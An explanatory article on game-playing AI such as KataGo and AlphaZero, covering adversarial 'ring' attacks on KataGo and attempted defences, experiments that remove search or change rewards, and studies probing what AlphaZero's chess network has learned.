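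A connected group of stones cannot be captured if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group without two eyes can die if the opponent surrounds it. In the attack, KataGo builds a large group that forms a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer be saved. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

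Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in almost the same way as KataGo, starting from random weights and rewarding it for winning. But it played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search looked ahead to KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose the replies.

An attacker that played at random would never beat a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early version that did not search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search more and more.

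The first successful attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, which discovered the ring. Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. It still won 97% of the time when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Search helped KataGo, but it could not make up for wrong evaluations in so many of the positions the search reached.

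Self-play had given KataGo little chance to correct those evaluations. Both sides in a self-play game use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, the side that could attack the ring also rates the attack as hopeless. Root noise might lead the search to try one attacking move, but the search would find no gain and drop it. The attack needs many such moves before it gains anything. If each depended on a separate draw with a 0.6% chance, even five in a row would happen only about once in 130 billion attempts.

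*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites earlier research on a related limitation. When every training game begins from the starting position, the network gets little practice in important positions that arise only after many moves.

### A human learns the trick

A strong human player can carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an internet server, with no computer help while he played. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

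PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* gives one of Kellin Pelrine's scores against AI as 14 wins in 15 games. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another player mentions a report that someone ranked 5-kyu, an ordinary club level, also succeeded.

People have also used the trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, strong programs that different teams trained separately. The original attacking program transferred less well, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but it still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. So the weakness is common to this family of programs rather than specific to one training run.

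### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo no longer had to reach such positions on its own to learn from them, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training, the attacker learned a slightly different ring attack and beat the May 2023 network in 47% of games.

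Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For one of the new defences, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other was a new Go program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's networks mainly combine information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that they might learn a local test for safety that fails on large rings.

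| Program attacked | Defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some games start from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, with more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
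| Transformer program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

These win rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. For example, the increase from 47% to 65% does not mean KataGo became easier to beat during 2023. The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new attacker beat the KataGo from the arms race in 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations.

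The transformer result is evidence that KataGo's type of network is not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training against an opponent that chooses moves in the same way does little to encourage exploration. They do not rule out a more general weakness in neural networks.

The arms race supports that second possibility. KataGo's training data contained plenty of ring attacks, since 18% of its games in each round were against the latest attacker. It learned to beat every attacker it had met, then lost to a new one that built its ring with a different shape inside. To a human player the differences are slight, and the same defence works against all of them. Self-play had failed to produce these positions, but even when researchers added them to the training data, the network learned too narrowly from them.

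Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, then cannot make the recapture it needs because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. The public training run has continued since then, and it is unclear how well its 2026 networks would withstand a newly trained attacker.

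## Experiments that remove or change one part

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by giving it an opponent from outside its own training. In another kind of experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of the program and see how its play changes. Most of these experiments measure playing strength, which is easier to measure than novelty but is a poor guide to it.

### Switching off the search

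Silver and colleagues entered the raw network from AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run in a tournament against the full program and its predecessors. This network played without search, while the other programs had five seconds per move.

AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 Elo with search, and its raw network, which plays without search, was rated 3,055. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 points means the raw network would be expected to win about 1 in 200,000 games against the full program. The raw network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search.

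These figures don't measure the separate contributions of the network and the search. The network learned its moves by copying searches, so it keeps what it learned from them even when the search is removed at play time. The search also depends on the network, and would play terribly with random priors and evaluations.

Chess shows the same pattern. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. They tested the policy and value outputs of AlphaZero's network separately. The policy-only player chose the most probable move. The value-only player evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the move leading to the position it rated worst for the opponent. Each program also tried 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the whole sequence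 of moves was right.

| Program | Search at play time | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | One move ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | One move ahead | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
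| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Search added about 690 rating points to AlphaZero and 570 to Leela, compared with the policy alone. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) puts AlphaZero's loss without search at about 1,000 points, probably because that figure refers to a longer search.

The value-only player was stronger than the policy-only player in both programs. It considers every legal move, while the policy-only player always plays the move its network ranks first. This may be why AlphaZero's puzzle score rises from 56% to 82%, since puzzles often depend on a move that looks bad at first. But the value-only player also runs its network about 30 times per turn instead of once, and some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

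Ruoss and colleagues trained their own network without having it play any games. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates.

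The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. It could not have achieved either rating by memorisation, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

This network plays without search, but it was trained on estimates that a version of Stockfish produced by searching. It finished about 410 rating points behind that version. A network can therefore store much of what a search finds, though this one did not store all of it.

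Leela's developers have since trained transformers on self-play games. In one example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the network finds the only move that draws and correctly rates the position as a draw. The position is a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. Looking further ahead often doesn't help an engine recognise a fortress, because the extra moves make no progress.

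*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the policy of BT4, a later Leela network, as grandmaster-level by itself. It also reports that BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100, but five games against someone well below grandmaster strength add little support for the claim.

Small games allow a more exact check, because researchers can compute the right result for every position. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played one such game optimally with search and much worse without it. Some of the drop may have occurred because the program without search sampled its moves from the policy's probabilities instead of always playing the most probable move.

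*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examines the legal positions of a game that AlphaZero had learned to play optimally. In many of these positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. So one output of a network can favor a good move while the other misjudges it, and a test of only one output could miss the disagreement.

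### Why strength is a poor guide to novelty

Two programs with similar ratings can differ considerably in the moves they find. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, their transformer was rated 2,299 and Leela's policy 2,292, but the transformer failed 4.6% of the puzzles and Leela's policy failed 11.4%.

A new strategy may also add very little strength. DeepMind's teaching tool gave one early 3-3 invasion a win probability just 0.1 percentage points higher than the alternative. A program that never learned the invasion would lose about 0.7 Elo points, even if every game reached that position. Detecting a difference that small would take about a million games. An experiment that measured only strength would therefore probably not show whether a program had learned the invasion, even though it changed how professionals play.

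A recent KataGo network gives move 37 a prior of about 25% before any search. Without search, such a network may favour moves that human players once rejected and still lose nearly every game to the full program because it misreads tactics. Its low rating would then not show whether it had learned the unfamiliar moves.

The 2,130-point gap in AlphaGo Zero's tournament explains why the full program wins, but not where its new moves came from. To find that out, researchers would have to check which moves disappear when they switch off the search.

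### Training without search

If researchers switch off search only during play, it has still shaped the program's training. To remove that influence, they have to train the program without search.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) compares two ways of learning Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. The first, expert iteration, is essentially the AlphaGo Zero loop, developed independently. The second is a variant of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Expert iteration learned faster and produced a much stronger player, which began training with random play and went on to beat the established Hex program MoHex 1.0.

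The paper's explanation is that expert iteration separates planning from generalisation. The network learns a plan only after the search has found it to be better in a particular position, whereas policy gradient has to play a plan before it can learn it.

Planning doesn't have to use a tree, however. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) plays out simulated games from the current position and updates the policy by policy gradient during them, so later simulations favour the moves that have been winning. In Hex this was only slightly weaker than tree search, and it also worked as the planner for expert iteration. Looking ahead seems to matter more than storing the results in a tree.

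Liu and Wang (2026) removed lookahead from both training and play in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*. Their program, QZero, also uses no human games. Its single network gives each move a number Q, an estimate of the reward the move will lead to. In training games, QZero picks each move with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is 0.081.

After the program has played a move, training shifts that move's Q towards this target:

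target = r - Σ π(a′) × (Q(s′, a′) - α log π(a′))

Here r is the reward, which is 0 until the game ends, and s′ is the position after the move. The sum runs over the opponent's replies a′, each with probability π(a′). A move is good if the opponent's replies to it are bad. The term with α gives extra credit for keeping several replies likely, so that the policy doesn't settle on one too early. The position s′ comes from a recorded game, so the program never tries out a continuation before it moves.

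QZero's training target depends on the network's own estimates, which are random at the start. In three attempts to train on this target from the beginning, the network ended up giving every move the same Q-value. Liu and Wang then added a first stage in which the network learned directly from the results of finished games, and all three attempts with that stage succeeded.

QZero treats unlikely moves differently from a policy gradient. If games usually end with a margin of nine points, one percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.14 under QZero's reward. The program then plays a move that it rates one percentage point below the best about a sixth as often as the best move. It plays a move that it rates five percentage points below about once for every 5,600 times it plays the best. If training raises the estimate for this lower-rated move until it equals the best, the two moves become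 equally likely at once. Under a policy gradient, the move's probability would have to grow from a tiny value through repeated multiplication.

The program still has to play a move to learn its value directly. Liu and Wang gave every move a minimum probability of 0.00003, so the program plays even a move with a very low Q about once in 33,000 visits to a position. As in AlphaGo, most positions occur far less often than that, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

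After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached 5-dan amateur against people on an online Go server, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. When they call QZero comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo's raw network, which they put at about 2,200. QZero is roughly 1,000 points below the full AlphaGo program that beat Fan Hui.

QZero's raw network is rated about 1,000 rating points below AlphaGo Zero's. Training without search can't be the only cause, because AlphaGo Zero used far more computation and QZero was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it. They also changed the reward so that the program would keep trying to gain points in decided games. A win by half a point earned QZero about 5.35, a win by 9 points earned 7 and a win by 99 points earned 9.

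The experiment shows that reward and self-play can produce strong amateur Go without tree search. Human players already had all the skills Liu and Wang list, such as life and death, territory, influence and ko fights, so the experiment does not show that reward and self-play can produce new strategies.

### Search without learning

Older chess programs offer the opposite test, because they searched but learned little or nothing from playing. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers largely designed the search rules and evaluation function of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the second game of that match, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made quiet moves that left Kasparov with no active play. Kasparov thought this so unlike a computer that he suspected human help and asked to see the machine's records.

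Deep Blue's engineers had put a great deal of human chess knowledge into its evaluation, so its surprises came from combining that knowledge with a search no person could do. Endgame tablebases need no such knowledge. A tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces, along with its correct result. A program builds it backwards from checkmate:

1. It marks every position in which the player to move is already checkmated as lost.
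2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes, and then marks all remaining positions as draws.

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson let the American grandmaster Walter Browne play a chess ending against a tablebase. Browne had a queen and the tablebase had a rook, which textbooks called a routine win for the queen. The tablebase defended by moving its rook away from its king, which they advised against, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. He succeeded only in a later attempt, after studying the ending.

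In the 1980s Thompson's tablebases also showed that two bishops win against a knight from almost every position, although it can take up to 66 moves. Endgame books had taught since the nineteenth century that the knight could hold out by reaching a particular defensive position. Grandmasters who played through such wins could confirm the result, but for long stretches they could not explain why one move was better than another.

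A program with no policy, self-play games or training found these moves, which were correct and new to human players. It needed only the rules, a definition of winning and enough memory to list every position. A program can therefore discover unfamiliar strategies without learning from reward, although the result of the game still defines what counts as a good move.

Listing every position with its outcome works only when the list is short enough. Complete chess tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32. For the full game, and for Go, a program has to choose which positions to examine. AlphaZero uses its network to make that choice, and no tablebase could be used to find out where the network's choices come from.

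### Human games in place of self-play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on the moves and results of amateur games played on an internet Go server. They then tested both kinds of network on professional games, which neither had trained on.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
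| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted moves better, but AlphaGo Zero predicted winners better, even though it had not been trained on human games. The paper's main text has this reversed for winners, but its table lists a lower error for AlphaGo Zero. When both used search, AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

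Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The prediction figures are weak evidence for this. AlphaGo Zero failed to predict the professionals' move in about half of all positions, but so did a network trained to copy people, because strong players often choose between several good moves. The two networks' accuracy differed by only about five percentage points. The larger AlphaGo Zero, which was much stronger than the smaller one, predicted professional moves slightly more often.

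Some of those five points could come from new strategies, and others from ordinary mistakes or a preference for one familiar move over another. A new corner sequence would barely change an average over thousands of positions.

The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human games changes several things at once. The human-trained network learned from a fixed set of amateur games and was trained on only the chosen move in each position. AlphaGo Zero learned from a growing supply of increasingly strong games and was trained on how a search had divided its visits among all the moves. Silver and colleagues also had to give game results very little weight in the human-trained network, to keep it from memorising them. The human-trained network's weaker play therefore does not show that human games are poor training material in general.

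Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer using only the positions from ordinary players' games, with evaluations supplied by Stockfish. The resulting network was much stronger than those players, which suggests that using positions from human games does not limit a network to the strength of the people who played them.

Monroe and colleagues made a similar comparison with a single network design, which could imitate people or help beat the best engines depending on whose games it learned from. They trained one version on fast games from Lichess, and it predicted the human move 57.1% of the time, more than any earlier program. Another version learned from an engine's self-play games and made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger.

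### Changing the reward

The usual reward is a number, but a program can also learn from a ranking. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, changed AlphaZero so that people only have to say which outcomes are better than others, for example that a quick win beats a slow one. After each game the program compares the outcome with those of recent self-play games and calculates the reward:

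reward = 2f - 1

Here f is the fraction of recent games that ended worse for that side. A result better than 80% of recent results earns a reward of 0.6. The same result earns less later in training, once the program achieves it regularly. The first games have no earlier results to compare with, so every outcome gets the same reward and play is random.

The researchers tested this on a tiny game with two chess kings on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end. Because they knew the perfect moves, they could measure how far each program fell short of perfect play.

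A program with the usual reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss often chose moves that kept a win available but delayed it, sometimes until the game timed out as a draw. AlphaGo showed the same kind of slack play when it was ahead. The program that learned from rankings started more slowly but eventually learned to win quickly and, when losing, to hold out as long as possible. A hand-written bonus for fast wins also worked.

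The experiment shows that the exact size of the reward matters less than how it ranks the outcomes. It doesn't show that a program can learn without reward, because the ranking still produces a number after every game. The game is also far too small to allow surprising strategies.

Go programs can learn to prefer larger wins too. In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) first tried their method on a 7-by-7 board. When one side was clearly ahead, some training games branched off with a different komi, so the program practised close games from positions that would otherwise have been decided. They then used the trained network to build a family of players that choose winning moves with a bigger margin.

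Zahavy and colleagues changed the reward to produce variety. They trained a single AlphaZero network to act as ten different chess players, using an extra input to tell it which one to be. The first player received the usual reward for the result. The other nine also received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from the most similar other player:

reward = λ × result + (1 - λ) × diversity bonus

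The bonus rewards two players for becoming more different when they are too similar, falls to zero at a chosen level of difference, and becomes a penalty beyond it. Without this limit, a player could earn a high reward by placing its pieces oddly, even if it lost.

The ten players came to play differently. One tended to develop its bishop on the long diagonal, for instance, and another castled later than the rest. Zahavy and colleagues counted the players' choices in 3,233 standard opening positions. The players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 simulations per move, the number used in training, but only 1.65 with 100,000. Either longer searches lead the players to the same best moves, or the players had learned to differ only at the search length used in training.

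The researchers also looked closely at eight popular openings, where the players chose only moves that grandmasters already play. At least in those openings, the bonus had made AlphaZero's play more varied without introducing moves new to humans.

The team of players was somewhat stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. The first player led AlphaZero by about 30 Elo points, although it received no diversity bonus. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the lead to 50, but the researchers made that choice using results from other games with the same opening. The games began from 74 unbalanced openings, which the chess author Matthew Sadler had selected to reduce draws, so the gain may differ in normal games.

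### Changing where the games start

A separate experiment by Zahavy and colleagues gives more evidence about what reward can do on its own. They collected puzzles that people can solve but chess engines often get wrong, including a small "Challenge" set with long solutions and a larger set of fortresses and similar positions. With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved 12% of the Challenge set and 4% of the larger set.

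They then trained AlphaZero again, starting some self-play games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. The learning method and the reward for winning stayed the same.

| Training | Challenge set | Fortresses and similar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Some games start from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Games also start from later positions in the solutions | 88.23% | 96.23% |
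| More random choice of moves as well | 94.11% | 96.23% |

AlphaZero learned most of the solutions with its usual reward. Ordinary self-play had failed because it rarely or never reached the puzzle positions, and when it did, it may not have tried enough moves. Starting from later positions in the solutions helped further, because otherwise a single mistake in a long sequence could keep the program from ever reaching the right ending. For these puzzles, what AlphaZero could learn from winning and losing depended heavily on which positions it trained on.

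The Challenge set has only 17 positions, and its percentages correspond to an increase from 2 solved to 13. The researchers also tested AlphaZero on the same puzzles it had trained on, so a high score doesn't mean it had learned to solve puzzles in general. When they split the second set in two and trained AlphaZero on one part, it solved 88% of the other, but it solved only 12% when they trained it on one type of position and tested it on another.

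Solving these puzzles is closer to a test of novelty than playing a match is, because the program has to find particular moves. However, people had composed the puzzles and knew the answers, so the experiment shows how a program can learn moves that are new to it but not to human players.

### Replacing the network

In 2017 Silver and colleagues tested how much of AlphaGo Zero's improvement came from its network design. They trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and combined each with the same search. Two used the older convolutional design from AlphaGo Lee, and two used a residual design, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. In each pair, one version used separate networks for policy and value, and the other used a single network with two outputs.

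All four networks had the same reward and training games. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero's full lead over AlphaGo Lee was 1,446 points. The first two figures come from a different test, so their sum isn't a share of that lead, but engineering decisions clearly account for much of the improvement.

The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at predicting winners. Silver and colleagues think it gained strength partly because it needs less computation, but more because learning both tasks forces the network to find features useful for both.

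### What a direct test of novelty would need

A direct test would use a list of positions instead of a match. In half of them, the best move would be one that strong human players often choose, and in the other half, one they almost never choose. Researchers would then remove one part of the program and compare how much its accuracy falls in each half. Suppose the full program finds 90% of the best moves in both halves, but without search it finds 80% of the familiar ones and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Search would then matter especially for finding unfamiliar moves, beyond its general effect on strength.

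Researchers have to decide which moves count as unfamiliar before seeing what the program plays. Monroe and colleagues' human-move predictor could help, since it accounts for the players' ratings. But it was trained on games played between 2023 and 2025, when people had already been copying engines for years. A test of AlphaZero would need a similar predictor trained only on games from before December 2017.

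The predictor's small probabilities would also have to be accurate, and its 57% accuracy on the most likely move doesn't guarantee that. This could be checked on the 884,049 positions Monroe and colleagues used to test their predictor. If each position offered one move with a predicted probability of 1 in 10,000, people should have played about 88 of those moves. A count far from 88 would mean that the predictor can't reliably identify rare moves.

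A program can easily produce unfamiliar moves if they don't have to be good, so the test also needs an independent measure of move quality. Tablebases provide one for chess endings. In Connect Four, a solved game, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compares the moves of several separately trained programs with the exact results and finds that strong programs still make mistakes. For full games of Go or chess, the measure would have to come from another engine running a long search, preferably one trained very differently from the program being tested.

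A program with no reward has nothing to learn from, so researchers could test the role of reward by shuffling the results instead of removing them. Each training game would receive the result of another game chosen at random. The program would still have self-play, search and a network that changes during training, but wins and losses would no longer depend on the moves. AlphaGo Zero's search also uses the rules to score any finished game it reaches, so the researchers would have to shuffle those scores too. Otherwise the network would still learn from the search which endings were won.

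Each version would need several training runs, since one run may by chance miss a move that another run of the same version finds. Zahavy and colleagues pooled the answers of three ordinary AlphaZero networks that differed only in their random start, and the group solved more puzzles than a single network.

Plans are harder to test than moves. AlphaZero's trapped-queen game against Stockfish depended on a pawn advance that took more than ten moves and helped only later. Testing single positions could show whether a program pushes the pawn, but not whether it carries out the rest of the plan. To test the whole plan, researchers would have to let each version play on from the position against the same strong opponent and ask chess experts who don't know which version is playing whether the plan appears.

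These experiments would take a lot of computing time but are feasible. If each run took 19 days, as Wu's KataGo run did, five versions with five runs each would take about 475 days on the same machines. A 9-by-9 board would take much less time, and there are also plenty of human games on that board to compare with.

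## What the networks know that human players did not

Two studies of AlphaZero examined the numbers its chess network computes while evaluating a position. The first looked for ideas that human players already had, and the second looked for ideas that were new to them.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero's chess network processes each position through 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. Nobody at DeepMind decided what any of these numbers should represent. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for familiar chess concepts in them.

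Here, a concept is any rule that turns a position into a number. One simple rule gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took more complicated rules from Stockfish 8, whose handwritten evaluation scored features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They also wrote 116 rules themselves.

To look for a concept in a layer, they trained a *probe*, a formula that tries to predict the concept's value from the activations z:

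prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + b

Training chose the weights w and the constant b on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. AlphaZero's network stayed fixed throughout. The researchers then scored the probe on positions it had not seen:

r² = 1 - (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

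The researchers kept the formula simple because a more powerful one might work out the concept from the position, whether or not AlphaZero had learned it. They also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. Those probes did badly for many concepts, so the higher scores later in training came from something the network had learned.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing for every layer, at many points in a training run of one million steps. Many concepts were hard to predict until about step 32,000 and then became much easier. Their 2021 preprint reports that from step 64,000 onwards, probes could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation from the network's activations after ten layers with an r² above 0.75.

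The researchers also did the reverse, predicting AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the human concepts. The weights in that formula show how closely each concept tracks the estimate at a given stage.

| Training step | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to help predict AlphaZero's evaluation |
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of the importance of material |
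| 25,000–60,000 | It adopts standard opening moves |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility carry substantial weight |
| 128,000 | The values of the pieces are close to the textbook ones |

Much of what AlphaZero learned early on is also taught to human beginners. For example, it learned roughly how many pawns a knight is worth, although its only reward was for the result of the game.

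A high score doesn't prove that the network uses a concept, because the network may compute something else that usually occurs alongside that concept. For example, in all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore an imminent capture because Stockfish's search will play out the exchange. McGrath and colleagues think AlphaZero's network must itself account for the capture, because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange.

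A worse limitation for the question of novelty is that probes can find only concepts someone has already defined. Most probe scores stop rising by about the tenth layer, so the other ten layers are choosing moves or computing things the probes don't test for. McGrath and colleagues also sorted the activations into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

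### Two histories of the opening

The same study compares AlphaZero's opening moves during training with five centuries of human games. It measures the variety of moves by their entropy, which is 0 bits when the same move is always played, 1 bit when two moves are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are.

| White's first move | Entropy | Equivalent to an even choice among |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 moves |
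| AlphaZero, after one million steps | 2.86 bits | About 7 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | About 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | About 3.7 |

Early chess players nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later players slowly added other first moves. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with every legal move equally likely and discarded most of them.

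The two final figures are not a fair comparison of move preferences. AlphaZero's probabilities come from training games that included deliberate randomness, which keeps some probability on every move. The earliest human figure is based on only 135 recorded games, the oldest from 1475. McGrath and colleagues also point out that the human record reflects the collective play of fairly expert people, while AlphaZero's includes its play as a beginner.

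A more telling result comes from training AlphaZero several times. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, White's third move brings a bishop out to b5. Black has two main replies, a pawn move to a6 and a knight move to f6 called the Berlin defence. For many years human theory rated the Berlin as slightly worse. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, then championed it at the top level, and many players now consider the two replies equally good. Four training runs that differed in their random starting weights gave these priors:

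| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin defence (knight to f6) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each of the four networks strongly prefers one reply, but they split evenly between the two. Someone who had seen only the second run might have concluded that human players had long been wrongly prejudiced against the Berlin, while the first run alone would have supported the traditional view. When two moves are about equally good, chance early in training can apparently determine which one the program plays from then on. A strong preference in a single network is therefore poor evidence that human players were wrong.

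Before he saw the study's other results, Kramnik also studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of one training run. In his view, the version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 largely because it evaluated king safety better, and the earlier version underestimated its attacks and long-term sacrifices. The version from step 128,000 sometimes accepted the same kind of sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material. Some of the sacrifices had worked because the step-32,000 version could not refute them.

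### Extracting an idea that has no name

The probes could not find concepts that appear in AlphaZero's chess but not in human chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Their four-stage procedure ends with a test on human grandmasters.

Researchers first checked whether AlphaZero had knowledge that human players lacked. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the AlphaZero network, recorded the activations, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. Two activations would count as one direction if, for example, one were always exactly twice the other.

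| Where they counted | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Policy layer | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in the policy layer. The board positions themselves were no more varied than those in the human games, so a wider range of positions does not explain the gap. But the network had trained on games like AlphaZero's, and it might represent them in finer detail for that reason alone. The extra directions also do not necessarily correspond to ideas, or to good ones.

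The second stage was to extract candidates. The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and picked positions in which they preferred different moves. Whatever separated the two versions had to be something AlphaZero learned late. In each position they ran the search and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others it had examined and rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation, that satisfied this condition at every step t:

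v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a worse one. The dot means multiplying each weight by its activation and adding up the results. Among all the lists that meet the condition, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero. (It needs some margin between the two sides, since a list of zeros would otherwise always qualify.)

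Suppose a layer had only two activations. Over two moves, the preferred continuation gives (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the worse one gives (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second activation is the same in both continuations, so all the weight goes on the first. The preferred plan has more of whatever the first activation measures. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality, so the preferred continuation had to score lower than the worse one.

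This yields a concept as a list of numbers, with no name or description. To see what it means in chess, the researchers searched for "prototypes", other positions in which the same numbers separated AlphaZero's plan from a worse one.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the candidate concepts would have been useless because they fitted only one position. The third stage tested whether a weaker program could learn them. The researchers used earlier versions of AlphaZero, saved during its training, as students. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained this student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

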